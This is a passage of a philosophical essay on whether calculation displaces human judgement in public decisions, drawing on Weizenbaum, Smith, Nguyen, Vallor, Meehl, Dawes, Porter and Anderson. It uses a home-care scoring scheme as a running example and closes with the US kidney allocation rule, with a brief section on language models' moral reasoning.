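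*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) applies Arendt's wider political thought to algorithms. For Arendt, a person judges a particular case by imagining how it looks to others, without a rule that settles the answer. The paper describes "Arendtian practices", in which people meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide together, sometimes starting something new. It argues that automated decisions leave less room for these practices, and would even if designers solved every problem of bias. In the home-care scheme, one such practice would be a meeting where the widow, her daughter and the assessor argued about what the widow needed. But a score displaces such meetings only if they took place before, and the paper accepts that unequal power often makes them hard or impossible.

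### Weizenbaum and Smith on what computers lack

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately, and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs would treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he argues that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He distinguishes deciding, which can be reduced to a procedure, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on the experience of living a human life. He finds it obscene even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

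Weizenbaum held that a recipe would count as a procedure only if there were a perfectly unambiguous language for cooking and all cooks were alike in everything to do with cooking. Similarly, a referee would have nothing to judge if the rules of a game were so complete that no two referees could disagree. So someone has to settle whatever competent people might disagree about before anyone can calculate an answer. For example, "needs help with dressing" becomes a matter for calculation once a ministry has said how many minutes dressing may take. Like Horkheimer, whom he cites, Weizenbaum feared that people would come to treat every real conflict of interests as a puzzle that calculation could solve.

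Weizenbaum's argument that computers are alien to human concerns is less persuasive as a guide to what they should do. A formula cannot experience loneliness, and in that sense it cannot know what the widow has lost. That doesn't mean it will treat her worse than a hurried or hostile assessor would, and she might reasonably prefer it. Still, his book had lasting influence. In *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) recalls that Weizenbaum inspired him to launch the journal *AI & Society*.

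*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, gives a more careful account of what computers lack. Smith calls the calculative rationality of present-day computers "reckoning", and reserves "judgement" for deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation. Both involve descriptions that simplify the world, but a person who judges cares about the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right. The assessor distrusts the score of 38 because she has seen how the widow spends her mornings. A system that only reckons has no stake in whether the description fits. Smith says, in a phrase borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, that such systems "don't give a damn". He feared that people would use reckoning where a task needs judgement, and that they would be so impressed by it that they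 came to expect no more than reckoning from each other.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised. It may be a good standard for intelligence, but it gives less guidance than Smith thinks on when to use AI. Nurses rightly rely on thermometers, which care about nothing, and a human official may not care about the people whose cases they decide. To decide whether a formula should allocate home care, a ministry must ask which parts of the task need commitment to the person, and Smith's definition doesn't answer that question.

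### The case that reckoning changes morality

A much bolder conclusion comes from three management scholars. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, take over Smith's terms and argue that reliance on reckoning may change human morality fundamentally and perhaps irreversibly. They take their idea of judgement from the American pragmatist John Dewey. On this view, a person who judges explores a troubled situation, imagines where each course of action would lead, and works out along the way which values are at stake. Their case runs roughly as follows:

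1. Morality and decisions shape each other. People decide in the light of moral norms, and ways of settling conflicts that prove satisfactory become norms in turn.
2. A person who judges works out which values matter while handling the case. A system that reckons takes its data as facts and its goals as given.
3. Judgement can include reckoning, but reckoning by itself excludes judgement.
4. So to make an algorithm decide morally, people must first turn judgement into fixed rules or data, and what they end up with is no longer judgement.
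5. People increasingly let reckoning settle decisions and mistake it for judgement.
6. People who do this gradually lose the ability to judge.
7. So reckoning may replace judgement and leave morality poorer, perhaps for good.

Premises 2 to 4 are conceptual. Premises 1, 5 and 6 are empirical, as is the conclusion's suggestion that the change might be permanent.

Decisions plausibly shape morality (premise 1), but this leaves open in which direction. Moser and colleagues cite the Dutch child benefit affair, in which a programme against fraud did so much harm that the government resigned in 2021. The affair shows the harm that reliance on reckoning can do, but the public also saw that harm and judged it intolerable. The Dutch may well have stricter views on automated accusations now than they had before.

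The definition of judgement in premise 2 causes more trouble. Moser and colleagues follow Dewey in holding that someone who merely applies a standard from outside is not judging. By this definition, an assessor who conscientiously works through a paper table of points isn't judging, so a computer that takes over the table displaces no judgement. On a looser definition, she judges whenever she decides whether a case falls under a rule, such as whether slow dressing counts as needing help. The computer then displaces a great deal of judgement, but judgement no longer looks like the opposite of following rules. The argument seems to rely on the strict definition to separate judgement from reckoning and on the loose one to make the loss look large.

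Premise 3 is true, but the asymmetry it describes is not enough to support Moser and colleagues' conclusion that reckoning may eventually replace judgement. A cook who tastes the sauce can also weigh the butter, while weighing by itself involves no tasting, yet nobody expects kitchen scales to replace tasting for that reason. Something else has to lead people to rely on reckoning. Moser and colleagues suggest that the cause is a belief that AI is faster and more accurate. This is a plausible explanation, but it needs evidence that people hold that belief and that it leads them to rely on reckoning.

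Moser and colleagues defend premise 4 by criticising three approaches to responsible AI that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum describes. First, designers can translate values into technical requirements, but then they settle the values before anyone has seen the case. Second, they can give the system a moral procedure of its own, perhaps based on surveys such as the Moral Machine, which asked people whom a driverless car should spare, but this treats what most people prefer as what is right. Third, professional bodies can write codes of conduct, but these have a poor record of controlling behaviour. These criticisms are reasonable, but Moser and colleagues also claim that algorithms need a universally valid morality, independent of time and place, and the home-care formula doesn't need one. The ministry only has to decide how to count slow dressing in one scheme for one year, and it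 can change its mind the next, though much then depends on how often it reconsiders.

Moser and colleagues give three examples to support premise 5. Drivers in Marseille followed their navigation systems into the harbour. Children learned to give digital assistants orders in a voice that their parents found rude. People who wear fitness trackers come to think of health as whatever the app reports. The trackers are the best example, because the number may change what a person is aiming at. The drivers still knew where they wanted to go, and the parents still believed in politeness. To explain how a number could change a person's aims, Moser and colleagues borrow the idea of a "technical image" from the philosopher Vilém Flusser. A medical scan looks like a picture of an organ, although a machine has computed it from scattered particles. Similarly, a score of 38 can look like a fact about the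 widow, although it describes a group.

Premise 6 needs a baseline, because organisations often stop people from questioning assumptions even without computers. Przegalinska makes this point in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, where she replies to a similar argument by Dariusz Jemielniak. One of her examples is research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that institutional routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. She argues that whether people and algorithms together reflect less than people alone is an empirical question, and that the evidence is mixed. Like Mökander and Schroeder, she adds that a written formula can open decisions to challenge.

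The claim that the loss of judgement would be irreversible is the part of the conclusion with the least support. Moser and colleagues compare AI with genetically modified organisms and invoke the precautionary principle. An altered gene that spreads among wild plants may be impossible to recall, but people can relearn a skill as long as somebody can still teach it, and Moser and colleagues themselves propose teaching more judgement in business schools. The loss would become permanent only if people could no longer tell that they had lost anything. C. Thi Nguyen and Shannon Vallor have given the fullest accounts of how that might happen.

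### How a metric becomes a value

Nguyen sets out his account in the paper *Value Capture* (2024) and the book *The Score* (2026). A person starts with values that are rich, subtle and hard to put into words. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to improve her health and ends up caring about her step count. Nguyen also draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be and which school would suit them. Afterwards, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

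To explain why numbers have this power, Nguyen takes an idea from the historian Theodore Porter. A large institution needs information that people in distant offices can use without knowing where it came from. Any employer can understand a grade, for example, while understanding a teacher's written comments on an essay takes some knowledge of the course. Removing context makes numbers usable elsewhere, but it also makes them fit particular lives badly. Numbers also feel clear, and people tend to stop thinking about a question once it feels clear. Pay, praise and comparison with others all come in the same units, so a person who thinks in those units finds it easier to justify herself.

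According to Nguyen, people who are captured in this way have outsourced their values. Normally, a person adjusts what she cares about as she learns how it works out in her own life. Someone who takes over an institution's metric has a goal that other people designed for other purposes and that she can't tailor. *The Score* contrasts this with games. A player adopts a board game's goal for an evening, enjoys the struggle and forgets the points afterwards, but an employee can't so easily drop a target her promotion depends on.

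Many people pursue metrics without undergoing value capture. An assessor may keep her clients' scores low because her manager rewards it, while thinking the exercise foolish. Value capture begins when she sees a low score and sincerely feels that the client is doing well, though her behaviour may look the same from outside. Adopting a simplified goal does not always involve value capture either. A man recovering from an operation may count his steps for six weeks because he has thought about it and knows he needs the discipline.

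Nguyen's account may also overrate the values people hold before metrics are introduced. Some of these values are rich and subtle, but others are vague, and vagueness can be convenient. Staff at a hospital that never counts its deaths can go on believing that they take excellent care of their patients. Nguyen accepts that large institutions cannot do without metrics. He shows how a metric could stop someone thinking about what to aim for without her noticing, but not how often this happens in welfare offices.

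### How people might lose moral skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher of technology Vallor begins with Aristotle's view that people become just or brave by practice, much as they learn a craft. They have to handle many particular cases, notice what matters in each, act, and learn from the results. Moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a skilled person may lack the will to act well. If a technology removes the occasions for practice, experienced people lose their skill and newcomers never learn it. Craftsmen's knowledge lost its value when factories automated their work, and Vallor worries about a similar loss of moral skill among soldiers who use automated weapons, people who conduct their friendships through new media, and families who leave care to robots.

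The last case is the closest to the home-care scheme. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Vallor argues that caring for someone also benefits the carer, because it is one of the main ways people learn empathy. An assessor who uses the score still visits the widow and practises noticing things, but she gets much less practice in weighing what she notices, because the formula does that. A colleague who has used the score since her first day may never have weighed a case herself, and so has nothing to compare the score with. Vallor's account therefore bears directly on irreversibility, because once the older assessors retire, the remaining staff may not realise that the office has lost this skill.

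The argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Practice improves judgement only if people find out how their decisions turned out, and an assessor who never hears what became of her clients may have learned little in twenty years. People also practise moral judgement at home, among friends and in the rest of their work. Vallor doesn't think the loss is inevitable, as her title indicates. Using a score for routine cases might give the assessor more time for difficult ones, from which she would learn more.

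### The reply that calculation depends on judgement

Some critics doubt that calculation could replace judgement even in principle. *Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (2024), a paper in *Philosophy and Technology*, accepts Arendt's contrast and uses it against her conclusion. If judgement and calculation differ so much in kind, one cannot simply take over the other's job. The paper draws on Kant, Arendt and the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, and its argument is roughly this:

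1. A calculation turns inputs into outputs according to its rules or its fit to data.
2. Nothing in that process makes the output mean anything or serve any purpose.
3. The output can settle a practical question only if somebody connects it to one.
4. Making that connection takes human judgement, either now or at some earlier time.
5. So calculation always depends on judgement and cannot replace it.

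One could describe the circuits of a traffic light perfectly without learning what the light is for. Someone who builds a machine for baking cakes must turn "a dash of salt" into a specific amount, released at a set moment over a set part of the bowl. The machine contains these decisions but cannot reconsider them. The paper therefore describes outputs as usable only in a "prejudiced" way, meaning that they carry earlier judgements forward without re-examining them. It doesn't regard this as always bad, since nobody can think everything through afresh. On Vietnam, it concludes that the experts did exercise judgement, but wrongly judged that their calculations captured reality.

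This is a good answer to the idea that a society could run on calculation with no judgement anywhere in it. When ticks go straight from the assessor's tablet to the payment office, the formula has not judged the widow's case. The office is acting on a judgement that the designers made years ago about people with her answers. What looked like the replacement of judgement is therefore better described as its relocation. (If the designers never thought about slow dressing, all that remains is the decision to rely on the formula anyway.)

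The reply doesn't show that relocating judgement is harmless. A lock can't decide who should enter a building, so a landlord who fits one must decide in advance who gets a key. But if he also dismisses the porter, nobody at the door can make an exception for a tenant who has lost her key.

The reply also leaves the problem of narrowing unsolved. The assessor may supply all the meaning that the number 38 has, as the reply requires, and still attend only to what is on the form. *Algorithms Don't Have A Future* itself warns that unreflective use of algorithms could impoverish people's capacity for judgement. It proposes that designers disclose the judgements and data behind a system, which would help an assessor who has the time to read the disclosure and the authority to act on it.

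### Language models that give reasons

Nearly all of these writers were thinking of systems that return a number, a class or a move in a game. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot respond to reasons as reasons. A robot may offer to carry someone's shopping, but it treats the person's aching arms only as an instruction, because it has no desires and has never felt an ache. She adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the objective people created them for.

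This no longer fits the outward behaviour of computers. A user can give a language model the assessor's notes and the ministry's formula and ask what is wrong with the scheme. A capable model will probably reply that hospital admissions are a poor measure of living well, and may well mention the choir. If the user then adds that the widow's daughter is about to move in, the model will usually revise its advice. Its developers trained it by optimising calculable quantities, but it produces sentences about ends, including criticism of a goal someone has set.

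*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral reasoning of six leading models with that of ordinary people and professional philosophers. It tested whether each could identify morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent verdict and notice missing information. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on short dilemmas that were standard in earlier research. In new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. A home visit is much more like these new scenarios, because nobody tells the assessor in advance that the choir matters.

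Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question without changing the choice. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts, using 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts. It found that results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well a model reasoned about moral questions. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have overcome some of the failures, but the *MoReBench* result is a reason to test for this rather than infer it from progress in other subjects.

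One can read these findings as evidence that the distinction between reckoning and judgement no longer holds. The models identify considerations, weigh them and question ends, which is much of what Dewey and Arendt meant by judging. Their mistakes include favouring inaction and missing what matters, but people make these mistakes too. On this reading, premise 2 of Moser and colleagues' argument was true of the systems they knew but is false of some later ones.

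The opposite reading is that the models imitate moral reasoning without doing any. An answer that changes with the wording of a question suggests that the system is responding to the words rather than the situation. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, call this the facsimile problem. They distinguish producing appropriate answers from producing them because of the morally relevant considerations, and they propose tests to tell the two apart. Such tests could show that a model's answers reliably depend on the right features of a case, but not that anything matters to the model, which is what Smith and Véliz require. Véliz holds that moral understanding requires the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so good advice alone would not be enough.

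The displacement claim is about what happens to people's judgement, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even if a model judges well, an assessor who leaves the weighing to it gets no more practice than she did with the score. A model may widen her view by mentioning the choir, which the form never did, but it may also mean that she doesn't have to notice the choir herself. It also makes narrowing harder to detect in the written reasons, because a model may draft a thoughtful paragraph about the widow's loneliness that the assessor signs without having thought about it.

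## Ethical arguments for deciding by calculation

The critics in the last two sections mostly assume that an official who calculates gives up something of moral value. Others argue nearly the opposite, that an official wrongs the people she decides about if she insists on her own judgement when a formula would do better. They add that a moral theory can itself recommend calculating, that numbers make officials answerable, and that a written formula shows which trade-offs its designers were willing to make.

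### Accuracy and consistency

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert's informal impression or a fixed rule makes better forecasts from facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count about 20 studies that had compared the two by 1954, and the rule did at least as well as the expert in all of them. In one, from 1943, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using test scores, school records, an interview and an eight-page form on each student's home and hobbies. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

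A much larger review in 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than experts in studies of health and behaviour. By Grove and Meehl's count, the rule was clearly better in 64 of the 136 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50 and 60 correct predictions in 100. The experts had usually seen everything the rule used and more. Their experience and training made little difference, and the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so a ministry can't use the review to decide which cases to leave to its experts.

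The rule need not even be a very good one, as Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed with graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Faculty members rated 111 psychology students some time after admission. The admissions committee's earlier ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Simply adding up each student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college, after putting them on a common scale, gave 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students.)

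Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In another of his examples, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' own codings predicted survival.

Part of the advantage is consistency. In a study at the University of Illinois, 80 judges predicted other students' grades, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Researchers then fitted a formula to each judge's predictions, and the formulas did better than the judges, averaging 0.50. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a tired or distracted judge may not. Formulas with random weights scored 0.51, provided each fact counted in the right direction,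 so the judges' opinions about which facts mattered most seem to have added nothing.

Dawes concludes that people deserve the best available method, and that officials who use a worse one cheat them. He also has a good argument about exceptions. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent rejects someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked. If the home-care budget is fixed, an assessor who gives a widow level 3 care because of her choir takes that care from an applicant whose choir nobody asked about. His argument counts against any assessor who makes exceptions only for people she happens to have got to know.

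But a study can measure accuracy only against an agreed outcome, and the assessor might make two different complaints. The first is a forecast that the widow is more likely to go into hospital than her score suggests, because she has been hiding her falls. Meehl discussed a similar case, in which a table gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but a colleague learns that he has broken his leg. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he wanted a record of how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one. A ministry can keep that record, and if the assessors' exceptions are less accurate than the score, it has good reason to overrule them.

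Or she might say that the choir matters whether or not it keeps the widow out of hospital. Neither admissions records nor the 136 studies can show whether she is right.

Dawes considers a related worry, that grades and faculty ratings are short-term and rather shallow outcomes. He replies that nobody has given a reason to expect experts to be better at predicting long-term ones. That is a fair answer if the outcome is merely far off, but it doesn't help if people disagree about what the outcome should be. Meehl claimed less than his admirers sometimes do. As Recht explains, he confined his argument to questions with a few possible answers and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. His argument would cover "Level 2 or level 3?" but not "What would make this woman's life better?"

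Consistency is also a limited argument for calculation. The form disadvantages all slow dressers, so it at least treats them alike. Whether that is better than depending on a sympathetic assessor is itself a moral question.

### What makes a decision right, and how to reach it

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard for whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, the method people use to decide what to do. John Stuart Mill relied on this distinction when critics complained that nobody has time to work out how each act would affect the general happiness. He answered that sailors don't have time to calculate the Nautical Almanac either, so they go to sea with the calculations already done.

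In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything and favours nobody, and so can work out the best act on each occasion. Human beings would do this badly, because they lack information and tend to bias the results in their own favour. Hare therefore thought they should live mostly by simple principles, and use critical thinking to choose the principles and to settle conflicts between them.

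Peter Railton argued in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) that a person who wants the best consequences may have good reason not to aim at them. His example is a husband, Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. If Juan calculated the general benefit of each kindness, he would be a worse husband and would probably do less good. He is still committed to good consequences, because he would change his way of life if he thought it did more harm than good.

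Hare and Railton used the distinction to explain why people should often not calculate, but it can also support calculating. Someone may judge that care ought to go to those who need it most, without favouritism, and conclude that officials should follow a table of points. Officials who follow the table are then applying a judgement she made in advance about a whole class of cases.

She might even forbid overrides for the applicants' sake. Suppose the score gives the wrong level of care in 12 cases out of 100, and assessors who could override it would correct 5 of those mistakes but make 9 new ones. Allowing overrides would then raise the total to 12 − 5 + 9 = 16 mistakes. But if the 5 mistakes that assessors correct are on average more than 1.8 times as bad as the 9 they make, the ministry should allow overrides.

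This comparison needs a standard for mistakes other than the score itself. If the ministry treats every departure from the score as an error, overrides can only add errors, and the ministry learns nothing from the calculation. The comparison also needs somebody to have thought explicitly about values, as the data scientists in Passi and Barocas's study rarely did, and to be able to reconsider them. A ministry that adopts an admissions score because hospitals have the data, and would keep it whatever it learned about older people's lives, can't defend itself by citing Hare or Railton, because it has a decision procedure without a criterion. Railton's description of Juan suggests checking for a criterion by asking what evidence would make the ministry change the score and whether anyone is collecting it.

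Bernard Williams doubted that the two kinds of thinking can be kept together. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described "Government House utilitarianism", named after the residences of British colonial governors, in which a few people do the theorising and everyone else follows rules without knowing what justifies them. The home-care scheme would fit this description if only ministry officials knew why the score leaves out company. Publishing the reasons would help, but the assessor would have a part in the critical thinking only if the ministry also acted on what she reported from her visits.

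### Numbers where officials lack trust

Theodore Porter, the historian on whom Nguyen draws, asked in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials turn to calculation, and found that experts often adopted strict numerical rules because outsiders distrusted them. French state engineers in the nineteenth century, who belonged to a secure elite, calculated a great deal but kept wide discretion over how to use the results. British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace an experienced actuary's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

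From 1936 Congress required the benefits of the US Army Corps of Engineers' flood-control projects to exceed their costs, while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures. The Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for measuring benefits. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

This can help people with little power. The widow can appeal against a wrongly ticked box, but hardly against a hostile assessor's bad impression of her. A journalist can check whether two districts treat the same answers alike. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a simple tally of 21 facts for predicting which Illinois prisoners would break parole. Recht notes that Burgess was arguing for a more liberal parole system. Burgess thought his method would be fairer and less political than the existing one.

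Porter's history also helps the critics, because people may stop arguing once they have a number, even if it is wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish the public's belief that someone is entitled to decide from the entitlement itself. They think the two are especially likely to diverge with automated systems, which look objective and which outsiders often cannot inspect. In their view, accuracy does not confer the entitlement either. For example, a retired statistician who could divide the home-care budget better than the ministry would still have no right to do so.

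Stone and Mittelstadt worry particularly about outside firms that end up making policy. One of their examples is Northpointe, whose COMPAS score gave it influence over which defendants courts detained before trial. Similarly, if a contractor writes the form used to assess home-care applicants, a widow who applies can vote against the minister responsible but not against the contractor's definition of need.

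Another reply to Porter's defenders is that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Some who make this claim want a forecast that takes account of everything about a person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the pattern of his life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments like this by pointing out that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as a statistician's table. Dawes makes a similar point about a young woman he overheard complaining that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. He says the university couldn't tell what she was like, but it couldn't have found out from an interview either.

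Others want someone who can change the decision to listen to their reasons. No forecast, however good, meets that demand. Moral particularism, the view that what counts as a reason varies from case to case, gives the demand some support. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, gives the example of a borrowed book. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend. But if the borrower learns that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it is no longer any reason to give it back to the friend.

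In home care, having a daughter next door usually reduces a woman's need for help, but it may increase that need if the daughter is taking her pension. A formula that gives each fact a fixed number of points cannot allow for this. Dawes himself says such additive formulas work well when a higher value of each fact points in the same direction regardless of the other facts. Particularists deny that moral reasons generally meet that condition.

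The designers could add a question about who handles the money, and then more questions, but particularists expect that there will always be more exceptions. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion from practice, because analysts have to fix their rules before anyone encounters the situation, whereas people who handle cases learn about exceptions and conflicts that they can never fully explain to the analysts.

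Particularism makes decisions harder to predict, which matters a good deal in public administration. The philosopher Brad Hooker has objected that nobody could rely on a thoroughgoing particularist, because nobody could tell in advance what such a person would treat as a reason. An assessor who may weigh anything could, for example, take the widow's accent into account. The argument therefore supports combining a score with a hearing, where someone must listen to objections and answer them with reasons, more than it supports a return to the assessor's unaided judgement.

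### Making trade-offs explicit

Mökander and Schroeder observe that people can argue about a goal once somebody has written it down. Dawes's main example comes from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts and argued for its bullet.

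The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet ought to do and, separately, asked ballistics experts how well each bullet did it. The policymakers cared about stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders but couldn't agree on how to weight them, so the researchers suggested equal weights. The city council accepted the highest-scoring bullet, which was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them.

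Writing down the aims helped by showing that the two sides disagreed less than they had thought, but it did less to resolve their remaining disagreement. Dawes adds in a footnote that no other bullet beat any of the best eight on both stopping power and harm, so choosing among those eight meant trading stopping power against harm. Equal weights settled that choice, although the policymakers had never agreed that the aims mattered equally.

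A formula also shows only the trade-offs that somebody wrote into it. Bellenguez and colleagues describe a firm that plans delivery rounds by hand. The planner tries to keep the distance short but can't examine every route, so the rounds usually have some slack and drivers can adapt them a little. An algorithm that minimises distance removes that slack. The drivers then lose rest in exchange for a shorter route, and the firm and the analyst may never have discussed that trade-off.

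Elizabeth Anderson's objection, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), applies even to trade-offs that everyone can see. She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use tools, respect strangers, admire paintings and love their friends. Someone who asks what sum of money would make up for a friend's death has misunderstood what it is to have a friend, whatever figure he arrives at.

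Anderson directs much of this against cost-benefit analysis, in which economists may infer the value of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. She replies that workers may take such jobs because they have families to support, and that the same people, as citizens, may want the law to make the work safe. On her account, the price doesn't bring their valuation of safety into the open. It puts in its place the way they would value a commodity. (Whether such values also lack any common unit, and so are incommensurable, is a further question.)

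A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on safety, and that any budget implies some rate of exchange between money and lives. Anderson can accept this, because it doesn't follow that officials should set the rate first and derive the budget from it. Similarly, parents who can afford only one holiday need not have put a price on their children's happiness.

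### The American kidney rule

Americans have argued in public for years about a formula that trades some people's lives against others'. CMAJ (2013) reported that more than 93,000 people were on the list for a kidney transplant and that 10 per cent died each year while waiting. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rule for offering kidneys from deceased donors. Under the rule of the early 2000s, patients moved up the list mainly by waiting. According to *The Kidney Allocation System* (2013), the network's board asked a committee in 2003 to review that rule, and public forums followed in Dallas in 2007 and St Louis in 2009.

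The committee at first favoured ranking patients largely by life-years from transplant, the years a patient could expect to live with the kidney minus the years expected without it. For example, a woman of 30 might expect 35 more years with a transplant and 20 without, and a man of 65 might expect 12 and 6. She would gain 15 years and he would gain 6, so she would come first even if he had waited much longer. The home-care example ranked the widow ahead of her neighbour by benefit in the same way. Ranking kidney patients by this method tends to favour the young.

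Critics called the proposal age discrimination. Its supporters could reply that a person who dies at 30 has missed more of life than one who dies at 65, and that everyone who reaches 65 was once 30. The two sides disagreed about whether the network should get as many years of life as possible from the kidneys or give each patient a fair chance of receiving one, and neither needed to find an error in the arithmetic to make its case.

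The committee gave up the proposal. In 2011 it suggested matching the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of patients who had the longest expected survival, and offering the others first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Supporters expected this to add about 15,000 years of life annually. The committee then dropped the 15-year rule as well, after government lawyers warned that it probably broke age discrimination law. It kept the matching of the best fifth and relied mainly on waiting time for the rest. The expected gain from this version was 8,380 years, according to CMAJ. If the two estimates are comparable, which is uncertain, the country gave up nearly 7,000 years of life annually to treat older patients more equally.

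The compromise didn't satisfy everyone, since age still helps determine a patient's expected survival. A woman who expected to one day need a place on the list told CMAJ that the transplant community was trying to "cherry pick" who should get a kidney.

The new rule took effect on 4 December 2014, after what Data & Society describes as more than a decade of debate and planning. It counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, whereas the old rule counted it from the day a patient joined the list. Dialysis Patient Citizens welcomed this change in *OPTN/UNOS Approves New Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation Policy* because some patients join late for lack of information about transplants. The rule also helps people whose blood type or immune system makes a match hard to find.

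Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code*, a summary of David Robinson's 2022 book of the same name, lists patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates among the people who built the rule. In an article quoted in *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), Robinson praises the transplant world for being "brutally honest" about the lives behind its work. However, the Russell Sage Foundation reports that he doesn't expect people ever to fully accept algorithms making hard moral decisions, though he thinks people can get fairer results by working on algorithms democratically.

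This episode supports the case for explicitness, because the committee had written the life-years proposal down and older patients could see what it would do to them. They couldn't have seen this in a surgeon's unspoken habits. But the episode also fits Anderson's argument. Many critics rejected the total as the thing to maximise, rather than just asking for a better weight for old age within it. The eventual rule allocates the best kidneys by one principle and most of the others by another. One could work out how many years of life it implicitly trades for a year of waiting, but the rule isn't based on any such figure.

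The public argument seems to have mattered at least as much as the formula. An explicit formula can go without public debate for a long time. For years, laboratories estimated kidney function with a publicly available equation that gave Black patients a higher figure than other patients with the same test result. As a result, many Black patients had to wait longer to qualify for the transplant waiting list. The transplant network banned the equation's use in 2022, and in 2023 required transplant programmes to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom it had delayed. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study that associates the correction with higher transplant rates among Black patients. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the rise. American Kidney Fund's *New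 Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years of waiting time.

The allocation rule has also changed since 2014. In 2021 the network stopped giving priority within fixed local areas, a system that could give patients a short drive apart very different chances, and began to use distance from the donor's hospital. It later removed the donor's race from the index of kidney quality, a change that American Kidney Fund's *Finalized change to OPTN calculation for deceased donor kidneys is a win* presents as a gain for health equity.

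The committee has since worked on a more thorough replacement, which would combine several considerations in a single score for each patient. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, published in 2025, describes a program that cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Committee members can now compare thousands of possible rules on a website and search for those that do best on several goals at once. When the program shows that one rule saves more years of life while another does more for patients who are hard to match, the members still have to choose between them.

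Even a settled rule doesn't decide every case. In January 2026, the OPTN board discussed organs allocated out of sequence and how much discretion physicians should have. A working group presented early proposals to make out-of-sequence allocation more transparent and to reduce the number of unused organs (OPTN, 2026).

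## What decision theory assumes about ends

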